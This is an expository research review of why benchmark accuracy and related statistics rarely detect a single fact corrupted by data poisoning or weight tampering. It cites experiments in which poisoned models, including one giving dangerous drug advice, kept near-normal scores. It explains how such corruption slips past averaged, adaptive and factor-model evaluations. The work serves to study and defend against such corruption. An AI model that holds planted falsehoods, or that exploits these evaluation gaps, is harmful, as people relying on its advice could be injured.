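A tester who has a clean model as well as the suspect one can remove much of this noise by giving both the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by counting only the disputed items. Let $b$ be the number that only the clean model got right, and $c$ the number that only the suspect model got right. The difference in accuracy is

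$$A_C - A_P = \frac{b-c}{N}.$$

If the two models are equally good, each of the $b+c$ disputed items is like the toss of a fair coin. The typical size of $b-c$ is then $\sqrt{b+c}$, and for large counts the test compares the two:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

In the MMLU comparison after training on the false capital of Spain, $b = 768$ and $c = 724$. The difference is 44 items and $\sqrt{1492}$ is about 39, so $z = 1.14$. Reaching 1.96 would have required a difference of about 76 items, which matches the interval Tian and Rizoiu report, about ±0.55 points around the measured gap. Treating the two scores as independent would have given an interval of about ±1.04 points. Pairing therefore roughly halved the uncertainty, but the test would still have missed a falsehood more than half the time if it reduced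 the model's correct answers by a net 70.

To have a good chance of detecting a loss, the true loss must be larger than the bare threshold. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test detects 80% of the time:

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{N}}, \qquad p_{\text{disc}} = \frac{b+c}{N}.$$

For the two models above, this minimum detectable effect is 0.77 points, or 108 items. It was 8.3 points for a comparison of two video systems on 200 questions, where one system alone was right on 18 and the other alone on 17. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% reliability.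 Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six.

The threshold depends on how many items the two models disagree on, whatever the reason. The spleen pair disagreed on only 434 items. The clean model was right on 232 of them and the poisoned model on 202, so a net difference of about 41 would have reached the threshold. That is still far more than the two items about the spleen's position.

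Models with similar scores often disagree on individual items for reasons unrelated to falsehoods, such as compression. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied models that had been compressed to make them cheaper to run. Many answers changed from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. These changes, which they called flips, left accuracy about the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured the effect in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The share of items that changed was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

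A few corrupted answers are easy to miss among so many ordinary changes. A tester could avoid averaging by reading through the disputed items one by one, but that means testing many claims, which produces many false alarms.

Singh also warns against reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". A test on 50 questions would rarely find a significant difference between two similar models. To show that two models are equivalent, a tester has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. For compressed models with a typical amount of disagreement on MMLU, Singh calculates that this takes at least 2,164 items for a margin of two points and 8,656 for one point. Few published comparisons come close to this standard. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical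 test to compare results.

### Noise from training

All of these intervals describe uncertainty from the choice of questions. They can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that a planted falsehood caused the difference, because models trained on identical data also differ.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 small models to measure noise in benchmark scores. Ten differed only in the order of their training data, and the other ten only in their random starting weights. Scores varied between runs and also within a single run. Over the last 30 saved versions of a model with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points, although the model was unlikely to have learned much science in that stretch of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a larger effect in fine-tuning, where the variation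 between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark.

More questions do not reduce this variation. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between otherwise identical training runs, and the clean and suspect models come from independent runs, the standard error of the gap between them is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{N} + 2\tau^2}.$$

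As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. If $\tau$ is half a point, which is modest for these experiments, the gap would have to exceed about 1.4 points to stand out, however long the benchmark is. On MMLU, a gap of that size is about 195 items.

Training both models with the same seed can help, since they then share some of the random variation in training, but it did not prevent the ten-point gap in one of Tian and Rizoiu's Spain runs. Averaging over many pairs would be safer, but few people outside a developer can train even one pair.

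### What a run of correct answers rules out

For a serious hazard, people want to know how bad things could be, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose a model answers $n$ randomly chosen questions and makes no error of the kind that matters. If its true error rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

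$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from a series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that did not appear in their trials. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

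To rule out a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs $n = 3/0.0001$, or about 30,000 correct answers. The last row of the table above has the same number of items, because it takes that many random draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted claim. If the fault is one false dose among a million medical claims, the tester needs about three million.

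Even those numbers hold only under ideal conditions. Each question has to be one that the corrupted model would get wrong, and the questions have to represent what people will ask. The tester must also be able to recognise the errors that matter. A model that scores 73% on MMLU gets about 3,800 questions wrong, so it does not have the clean record that the rule requires. The tester would have to examine each wrong answer and decide whether it reflects corruption or ordinary ignorance.

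Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful output. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set, produces a harmful answer, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be almost 0.6%. Such a result is useful evidence about common failures, since 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a 1% rate, but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that 520 clean answers lower the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 23%.

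### Average accuracy and expected harm

A rate of 1 in 10,000 may sound acceptable, and for many kinds of error it is. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many people ask the question and what happens to those who believe the answer. If users ask $Q$ questions in total, the expected harm is

$$H = Q\sum_j f_j\,e_j\,h_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the share of questions that concern claim $j$, $e_j$ is the chance that the model gets it wrong, and $h_j$ is the average harm from one wrong answer. Accuracy replaces these weights with equal ones for every item in the benchmark and zero for every claim outside it.

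If a service answers 100 million questions a day and one in 100,000 asks for the maximum dose of a particular drug, it answers 1,000 such questions a day. A model that gives a false dose 90% of the time would misinform 900 people a day, or about 330,000 a year. On a benchmark of 14,042 items with one question about that dose, this error would lower the model's expected score by 0.006 percentage points. On a benchmark without such a question, it would not lower the score at all. A second model that knows the correct dose but has forgotten 140 facts about minor celebrities, all tested by the benchmark, would lose about one percentage point, so anyone choosing by score would pick the model that gives the dangerous dose.

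*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler version of this sum, multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure, and assumes that failures are independent. The expected number of failures is the same without that assumption, but the assumption is unrealistic for corrupted knowledge. A model that has firmly learned a wrong dose tends to give it to everyone, so asking again seems to confirm it, whereas a user who twice asks a model that answers at random may get two different answers and become suspicious.

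### Whether larger benchmarks would solve the problem

A larger benchmark is more likely to cover rare falsehoods that a small one misses, provided that the added items come from areas the small one left out. If one claim in 10,000 is corrupted, a benchmark of 30,000 items drawn at random has a 95% chance of testing at least one corrupted claim.

The average score hardly benefits. When $N$ grows, $k$ grows in proportion, so the expected fall stays at $qd$, which is at most 0.01 points in this example. Only the noise shrinks, and it shrinks slowly. Kotawala gives the number of items needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models with 80% reliability, which is approximately

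$$N^{*} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p_{\text{disc}}}{\delta^2}.$$

In the best case, the two models agree on everything except the corrupted claims. Then $p_{\text{disc}}$ and $\delta$ are both 0.0001, and $N^{*}$ is about 79,000. If the models disagree as often as Tian and Rizoiu's Spain pair did, on 10.6% of items, $N^{*}$ is about 83 million. Even with that many items, variation between training runs would be much larger than a difference of 0.01 percentage points.

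Software could generate millions of questions, but the answer key would need to be very accurate. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, the key's errors would outnumber the corrupted claims ten to one. A clean model would help identify those errors, since its answers would usually differ from the key there too. Without one, a tester would have to check each of the tested model's apparent errors against another source.

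A large benchmark is more useful if the tester looks at individual answers rather than the average. A model with 73% accuracy would get about 8,100 of 30,000 items wrong, and about three of those would concern corrupted claims. The falsehood would probably be among them, but experts would have to check a great many answers to find it.

Asking better questions improves a test with less effort than asking more questions. Kaur compares two tests. The first reveals a fault in 90% of trials on an unsafe model and 10% on an acceptable one. For the second, those rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. One clean result from the first test provides as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 from the second. A direct question about a drug's maximum dose could be nearly as informative as the first test if training had changed the dose the model gives, but a tester would need a reason to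 ask about that drug.

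## What a knowledge score can validly be taken to show

Even an exact benchmark score does not establish what it is evidence of. A rain gauge accurate to a tenth of a millimetre does not measure whether the water is safe to drink. Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem for about seventy years because they test attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about it.

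### Validating a claim rather than a test

An employer who hires people by their scores on a block-moving test can check the test later by seeing whether the high scorers did better work. A test of anxiety is harder to check, because a psychiatrist's rating may be no more trustworthy than the test. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that the tester state a theory of the construct, derive predictions from it and test them. In their example, students with high scores on a test of proneness to anxiety should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as tense. If the scores also rose with social class or career ambitions, the test might be measuring something else.

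Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and each kind of inference needs its own evidence. In their example, students who scored high for engineering on a careers questionnaire had mostly become engineers 19 years later. That result supports the engineering scale but gives only a weak reason to trust the art scale, because artistic interests may settle later in life. By the same reasoning, evidence that MMLU ranks models correctly by general knowledge is only a weak reason to trust it as a test of whether a model knows a particular drug dose.

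Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described two threats to validity that can affect the same test at once. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of what it should measure. A medical benchmark with no question about a particular drug underrepresents knowledge of medicines, however good its other questions are. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

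The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the score. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam's difficult prose penalises poor readers, or too easy, as when some candidates have already seen the passage in a reading test. With language models, scoring errors can lower a score and leaked questions can raise it. One model's MMLU score fell to 21.1% when Verma's scorer looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

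Whether a source of variation in scores is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematical ideas could distort a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu's clean and poisoned models both lost MMLU points in further training. That loss may be informative to someone measuring how much the models know, but it is noise to someone trying to find out which model has learned a falsehood.

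### How much a model knows and whether its knowledge is intact

Suppose a field contains $M$ true claims, such as a statement of a drug's maximum dose. A model holds the truth about $T$ of them, has no firm view on $U$ and holds a falsehood about $F$, so that $T + U + F = M$. The amount of its knowledge is the share $T/M$. Integrity is a separate property, defined for each claim. The model's knowledge of a claim is intact unless a falsehood has replaced a truth the model would otherwise hold.

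A model can have a great deal of knowledge and poor integrity. Suppose a small model is right about 7,000 of 10,000 medical claims and has no stable answer for the rest, while a large model is right about 9,999 but consistently treats a fatal dose of a common painkiller as safe. The large model is the better source on nearly everything. On the painkiller, the small model is less dangerous even if it doesn't know the dose, because its answers will vary.

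Multiple-choice scoring blurs the difference between not knowing something and believing something false. On a question with four options, a model with no firm view guesses correctly a quarter of the time, while a model that firmly believes one of the wrong options is never right. On a one-point question about a safe dose, a model that does not know the answer therefore scores, on average, only a quarter of a point more than a model that believes a fatal dose is safe.

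A high amount of knowledge also guarantees little about any particular list of claims. Suppose that 50 claims in a field are so important that a wrong answer to any of them could kill someone. If a model is right about 95% of all claims and its errors fall at random, the chance that it is right about all 50 is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

To have a 95% chance of being right about the whole list, it would need a roughly 99.9% chance of being right about each claim.

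Models learn common facts better than rare ones, and many safety-critical facts are common because textbooks, leaflets and websites repeat them. A model that scores 95% on a broad medical test may well give the correct standard dose for every common painkiller. But this inference depends on the model having learned those doses from ordinary training text. A poisoned data set or an edit to the weights can corrupt one chosen claim and leave the rest of the model's knowledge almost unchanged.

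### From a high score to safe reliance

Validation research can produce a lot of evidence without addressing the claim in doubt. Kane (1990) complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that test developers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but little on which evidence to collect, which encouraged them to choose whatever was convenient. The remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from the score to a conclusion or decision, including its assumptions, and concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions.

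Consider a hospital that wants to use a model because it scored 90% on a medical benchmark. Its reasoning might run as follows:

1. The score correctly records the model's answers.
2. The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. A model that does well on such questions knows a lot of medicine.
4. A model that knows a lot of medicine is right about the particular claims on which patients' safety depends.
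5. A model that is right about those claims will apply them correctly when it gives advice.
6. It is therefore safe to rely on the model.

Recording errors occur, but a second scoring method usually exposes them. A tester can also write new questions to check whether the score holds up. For GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, Bean and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions, probably because models had seen the originals in training. Inferring knowledge of medicine from exam answers is less certain, since a model can exploit clues in the wording of the options. Still, a model could hardly score 90% on new questions without knowing a good deal of medicine.

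A model can know a lot of medicine and still be wrong about the claims that matter, so the hospital's argument fails when it relies on the first to establish the second. All the earlier premises can be true of a model that has learned a potentially fatal falsehood. Yang and colleagues' poisoned GPT-4o is close to an actual case. It recommended a dangerous drug combination to most patients but scored less than a point below its clean control on MedQA. The model's advice may not reflect its beliefs, but the hospital's conclusion is about advice.

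People rarely question the inference from exam score to knowledge when the candidate is human. A newly qualified doctor who has passed the licensing exam probably knows the standard doses, since they came up repeatedly in years of teaching before the exam. But a student who learned one wrong dose from a misprinted textbook could still pass with distinction. This weakness is tolerable in medicine because exams are only one of several safeguards. New doctors work under supervision, pharmacists check prescriptions, and a single doctor's error reaches only that doctor's patients. A hospital that treats a model's exam score like a doctor's is relying on an inference that was acceptable for doctors because of those other safeguards.

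The hospital could repair its argument by adding the premise that nothing has altered the model's knowledge of the safety-critical claims. This would make the conclusion about the model's knowledge much more plausible, but the benchmark score does not support the premise. The hospital would need other evidence, such as records of the training data or the model's answers to direct questions about the claims.

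The last premise can fail independently, because a model may give the right answer in an exam and the wrong one in practice.

### Changing the attribute and watching the score

Correlation can be a poor guide to what a test measures. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of reading ability. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) instead defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

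For Borsboom and colleagues, whether a test is valid is a fact about the world, like whether a thermometer responds to heat, and it holds whether or not anyone has evidence for it. This conflicts with Messick's view, in which validity is a judgement about how well evidence supports an interpretation of the scores and the actions based on it. The disagreement matters less in practice, since both sides have reason to value experiments that change the attribute and check whether the score changes.

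Cronbach and Meehl describe an early example. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery, but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He concluded that the maze was the better measure of the ability to plan. His argument assumes that surgery had damaged that ability, which the maze results could not establish without circularity.

Corruption experiments have the same structure but a firmer starting point, because the experimenter chooses which claim to change and can use a clean control to keep the rest of the training the same. In Tian and Rizoiu's spleen experiment, direct questions exposed the falsehood, but neither the MMLU score nor the two MMLU questions about the spleen's position did. The benchmark, like the verbal tests in Porteus's study, missed a change that a more targeted test detected immediately.

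Such a result does not prove that the falsehood had no effect on the score. The two relevant items are more informative than the total because an effect should have appeared in them, and none did.

The causal evidence is much more favourable for the amount of knowledge than for its integrity. Larger models trained on more text do better on a wide range of benchmarks, plausibly in part because they have learned more facts. They also reason better and follow instructions more reliably, so the improvement cannot be credited to knowledge alone. But scores do respond strongly to changes in the amount of knowledge. A benchmark can therefore be a valid measure of how much a model knows without being a valid test of whether that knowledge is corrupted.

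One problem with the causal definition is that it sets no minimum size for the effect. If a benchmark contains one question about a drug's dose and corruption makes the model fail it, the falsehood has changed the score, so the benchmark is technically valid for that claim. But so small a change is useless to anyone who sees only the total, so in practice only the result on that question is a valid test of the claim.

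The definition also doesn't require the score to move in a consistent direction. Hughes and colleagues' tampering raised some TruthfulQA scores and lowered others, so the scores responded to the tampering but were not much use as a measure of it.

*Rethinking psychological measurement*, by Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, develops the causal view by separating a test's potential for validity from the validity it realises. A similar distinction fits the two spleen questions, which are about the right fact and could have revealed the falsehood, but did not in this experiment.

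The attribute must also exist for a score to measure it. A model probably has no single overall level of integrity. Instead, for each claim, it has a stable disposition to assert and use the truth, a stable disposition to assert and use the falsehood, or neither. Combining these separate conditions into one integrity score would bring back the problem of averaging.

Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Exploring perspectives on validity in conceptual psychometrics*, cite work by Borgstede and Eggert, who reject the vocabulary of validity because they think it rests on an unscientific folk psychology. The objection has some force against tests of "reasoning" or "understanding", since people disagree about what those words mean, but little against a test of whether a model puts the spleen on the left, since that claim is definite and an experimenter can deliberately change it.

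### What benchmark developers offer as evidence

Developers often give no reason to think that a benchmark measures what they say it does. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. While 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used in 16.0% of the papers. To choose questions, 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone, and another 27.0% combined it with other methods.

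The figure of 53.4% is based on a lenient standard, since it includes papers that pointed to their use of realistic tasks and papers whose developers suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities, a third with human performance and a third with a more realistic setting. These comparisons are useful, but none involves changing what a model knows and checking whether its score changes accordingly. Comparisons with human performance may even encourage the mistaken inference about safety, because describing a model as "better than doctors" suggests that it has the other qualities that doctors who pass the exam usually have.

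These percentages are approximate. Forty-six papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist venues, so it may not represent medical tests well.

Of Bean and colleagues' recommendations, error analysis is the most relevant to corrupted knowledge. They want developers to find out which kinds of mistakes models make and whether those mistakes reflect the ability under test. This analysis can reveal a dangerous answer, but only if the benchmark includes a question that involves the falsehood.

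### Whether agreement between benchmarks could help

If one benchmark is unreliable, several together may be better. A mathematician who scores well on five different mathematics tests is unlikely to owe all five results to luck. Psychologists formalise this idea with latent factor models, which explain many observed scores by a few unobserved abilities. In the simplest version, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

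$$x_{mb} = \mu_b + \lambda_b\,\eta_m + \varepsilon_{mb},$$

where $\mu_b$ is the benchmark's average score, $\eta_m$ is the model's ability, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is everything else. If two benchmarks both depend on $\eta$, models that do well on one will tend to do well on the other. Statisticians work backwards from this pattern to estimate $\eta$.

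*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the approach to language models and finds a problem that has no equivalent in human populations. Size predicts performance so strongly that the ability extracted by an ordinary factor model is often little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters. Computer scientists have a rival method based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a language model's size and its performance, but it does not account for measurement error.

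The thesis combines the two in what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model. Size influences a model's abilities, and the abilities influence its scores, with some error. In simplified form, this adds an equation for ability:

$$\eta_m = \gamma\,s_m + \zeta_m,$$

where $s_m$ is the model's size on a suitable scale, $\gamma$ is the effect of size, and $\zeta_m$ is the part of its ability that size does not explain. Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. It described the data better than ordinary factor models, after allowing for complexity, and its estimates of ability predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

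This is a real advance in measuring ability, and it could reduce the damage from leaked questions or errors in one benchmark's answer key. It would not reveal a falsehood that every benchmark misses. An estimate of ability is roughly a weighted sum of the scores, so if corruption changes the expected score on benchmark $b$ by $\delta_b$, it changes the estimate by

$$\Delta\hat\eta \approx \sum_b w_b\,\delta_b,$$

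where $w_b$ is the weight of each benchmark. If every $\delta_b$ is zero, so is the sum, whatever the weights and however many benchmarks there are. A corrupted model and its clean twin would get the same estimate. Worse, a tester would have more confidence in it, because all the benchmarks agreed.

Combining measurements works well when their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. Kearns uses this principle to argue that many mathematics benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them. But gaps in coverage are not independent. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, so a claim that examiners rarely ask about may be missing from dozens of benchmarks for the same reason. They also found that 31.2% used language models to generate questions. If such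 a model had learned a falsehood from the same web text as the model being tested, the answer key could list the falsehood as correct.

A factor model could help detect broader corruption that changes some benchmark scores and leaves others alone, as some of Hughes and colleagues' backdoors did. It predicts each score from the others, so a score far from its prediction stands out. The analyst would have to look for such scores deliberately, because the equation assigns any deviation to $\varepsilon$, the measurement error term. A single false dose would change a score by far less than the error of any realistic prediction.

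A factor model fitted to the scores of a large collection of ordinary models will not identify integrity as a separate ability, either. It infers abilities from how scores vary together across models, and corrupted knowledge produces no such shared variation if few models in the collection have it or if it does not show in their scores.

### The claims people make from scores

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that developers built them to compare abilities, not to certify that every fact in a model is sound. On this view, the corruption experiments show that benchmarks miss something they were not designed to detect, which does not make them invalid for comparing abilities.

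*Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* supports part of this defence. In it, Cizek argues that people have used "validity" for two incompatible concerns: whether evidence supports the intended meaning of a score, and whether it supports a particular use of the test. A benchmark score may be a good measure of how much medicine a model knows even if a hospital uses it badly, and the hospital has to justify that use.

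The reply is weaker as a defence of how people use benchmarks, because users often claim more than a comparison of exam results. MMLU, for example, has "understanding" in its name. According to Kearns, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so they describe a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when its results are interpreted as showing logical reasoning.

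None of these is a claim that a model's knowledge is intact. Hughes and colleagues come closer in their research on tampering, where they conclude that basic monitoring can flag a tampered model. Evidence that benchmarks rank ability well does not support that conclusion, because it is directly about detecting corruption.

When people infer from a high score that a model is safe to rely on, they probably leave the inference unstated more often than they state it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns against this inference. The warning makes sense only if some readers are likely to draw it, but it does not show how often hospitals or other buyers do. The case against benchmarks is therefore stronger as a criticism of this tempting inference than as a criticism of the people who built the benchmarks.

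Cronbach and Meehl endorse the rule that a test's manual should report evidence for each type of inference the publisher recommends. Under this rule, a benchmark developer who recommends only comparisons of general medical knowledge needs evidence only for those. But a company that cites the same score to show that its model gives safe advice is recommending a new inference and must supply the evidence for it.

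In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask developers to state what their benchmark covers and to acknowledge what it leaves out. The developers of a medical benchmark could make the limit plain by adding one sentence saying that the score estimates the share of questions of this kind that a model answers correctly, and that it is not evidence that the model's answer about any particular drug is safe.

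## Which questions respond when a fact is corrupted

When Tian and Rizoiu corrupted a model's knowledge of where the spleen is, 12 direct questions detected the change, but MMLU's two questions on the subject did not. Education researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1960s because they wanted to know which exam questions could show that teaching had worked.

### Questions that respond to teaching

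Popham (2007), in *Accountability Tests' Instructional Insensitivity*, compares many American school tests to a thermometer that heat does not affect. Good teaching barely changes the results, which depend more on pupils' family backgrounds. These tests lack instructional sensitivity, the degree to which results reflect how well pupils were taught the material tested. Individual questions also vary in instructional sensitivity.

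The simplest measure for a question dates from 1966, when Cox and Vargas proposed asking it before a course and again afterwards. If $p$ is the share of pupils who answer correctly, the index is

$$D = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}.$$

If 30% of pupils get a question right before the course and 80% get it right afterwards, the question has an index of 0.5. An index near zero can mean that the pupils already knew the material, that they did not learn it, or that the question tests something else.

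*Assessing Instructional Sensitivity Using the Pre-Post Difference Index* (2018) recommends the index to community educators as a tool that needs no technical training. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, objects that the index requires two rounds of testing and that its value depends on which pupils take part. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but none is commonly accepted, according to Naumann et al. (2014). Polikoff (2010), in *Instructional Sensitivity as a Psychometric Property of Assessments*, notes that test developers rarely, if ever, investigate instructional sensitivity.

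### Replacing pupils with models

The same subtraction works for corrupted knowledge, with the order reversed because corruption should lower the share of correct answers. For question $j$,

$$D_j = p_{\text{clean},j} - p_{\text{corrupted},j}.$$

In the spleen experiment, each of the 12 direct questions has an index of 1, and both MMLU questions about the spleen's position have an index of 0.

The index's first term has to come from a clean control. On MMLU's 135 anatomy questions, Tian and Rizoiu's base model got 106 right, the clean control 84 and the poisoned model 85. The average index is 0.16 if the first term comes from the base model, so anatomy looks like a good detector of a false belief about the spleen. With the control as the first term, the average is slightly below zero. Across the whole benchmark, the base model correctly answered 440 questions that all four trained models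 got wrong. Two of those four had learned only true statements, so these questions respond to further training whether or not it contains falsehoods.

A similar problem affects *Layer of Truth*, in which Churina and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts, varying the share of false passages. The three-billion-parameter model scored 0.529 on HellaSwag before this training and averaged between 0.367 and 0.408 afterwards, depending on the share. The researchers attribute the drop to the false text. But a control trained for just as long on unpoisoned text also lost about 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and no poisoned version of that size lost more than 0.18, so most of the drop probably came from the extra training. The seven-billion-parameter model lost more, but it had no such control.

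A class of pupils also gives a proportion of correct answers to each question, which a pair of models does not. If each model answers a question once, $D_j$ can only be 1, 0 or −1, and incidental details of presentation can determine which. Tian and Rizoiu put MMLU's options in four different orders and found that the clean model from their Spain experiment kept the same answer on only 55.7% of questions. On MMLU's Moral Scenarios section, the gap between the poisoned and clean models ranged from 13.3 points in the clean model's favour to 8.4 points in the poisoned model's favour, depending on the order. A usable index needs an average over several orders, wordings or training runs. The zeros for the two MMLU spleen questions come from one pair of models, so they are weaker evidence than the 12 reversals.

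### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Benchmark designers who select questions statistically usually rely on item response theory, which describes how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In the two-parameter version, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. If $a_j$ is low, the curve is nearly flat, and strong test-takers do little better than weak ones.

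One answer tells a tester more about ability on some questions than on others. The usual measure is the Fisher information,

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

A question's information is largest when $P_j = 0.5$, where it equals $0.25\,a_j^2$. When the test-taker has a 99% chance of being right, it is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times a_j^2$, or about $0.0099\,a_j^2$. With equal discrimination, the easy question therefore gives about a twenty-fifth as much information. A correct answer was already almost certain, so it hardly changes the estimate of ability.

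School test developers arrived at the same preference through a related calculation. Edutopia, an education website, explains that a question spreads pupils' scores most when about half of them answer it correctly. *Greater Test Scores Often Mean Less Authentic Learning* (2019), on the Gadfly on the Wall Blog, reports Popham's account that developers therefore usually discard questions that 80% or more of pupils answer correctly, however important the content. If teachers make sure every pupil learns a basic safety rule, developers are likely to drop a question about it.

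Easy questions are close to ideal for detecting a corrupted fact, provided they ask about that fact, even though they are nearly useless for ranking clean models. Suppose a corrupted model always gives the false answer. If clean models get a question right 99% of the time, a wrong answer is 100 times as likely from the corrupted model as from a clean one. If clean models get it right half the time, a wrong answer is only twice as likely from the corrupted model.

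Van der Linden's remedy for the weaknesses of the 1966 index would not help here. It judges a question by its information at the score that separates pupils who have mastered the material from those who have not. This suits a class in which pupils have learned different amounts, but one false claim leaves a model's overall ability almost unchanged. The curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer therefore predicts the same answers from the clean and corrupted models. The corruption appears as a departure from that curve, which a tester can find only by comparing models of equal ability on that question.

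### Benchmarks that adapt to the model

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item information to choose which questions to ask. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues fitted the two-parameter curve to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, fitting each benchmark separately. To test a new model, their program asks one question, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and then asks the remaining question with the most information at that ability. It repeats these steps until it has asked a fixed number of questions. The final score is the ability estimate rather than the share of correct answers.

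This works well for its purpose. The researchers tested how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten adaptive questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random questions. Fifty adaptive questions predicted rank slightly better than accuracy on the full benchmarks did. The adaptive scores also fluctuated much less from one checkpoint to the next.

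An adaptive benchmark chooses harder questions as a model improves. When Hofmann and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of an OLMo model on HellaSwag, their method chose very easy questions at first and progressively harder ones later. A capable model would therefore seldom get a question that nearly every capable model answers correctly. Questions about basic facts are often like this, and corrupting some of those facts, such as the usual maximum dose of a common painkiller, would do the most harm. So an adaptive benchmark will tend to leave out the questions that would reveal the most dangerous changes. The same should apply to methods that shorten a benchmark by keeping its most informative questions, and more directly to methods that keep only its hardest ones.

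This is an inference from the formula, since Hofmann and colleagues did not test models with corrupted facts. Their closest evidence concerns Amber, a model whose accuracy on TruthfulQA fell during training. When they first fitted a single ability scale to all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability rose. The scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general upward trend, which concealed that the model was becoming less truthful. They noticed this and fitted each benchmark separately, but that does not help detect a corrupted basic fact within one benchmark.

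In *Layer of Truth*, the same training shifted models' preferences further on concrete, frequently mentioned facts than on specialised facts or ones tied to a particular time. This finding is tentative because the study used only 52 facts and small models. If it holds more widely, the facts most open to corruption are also among those an efficient benchmark is least likely to include.

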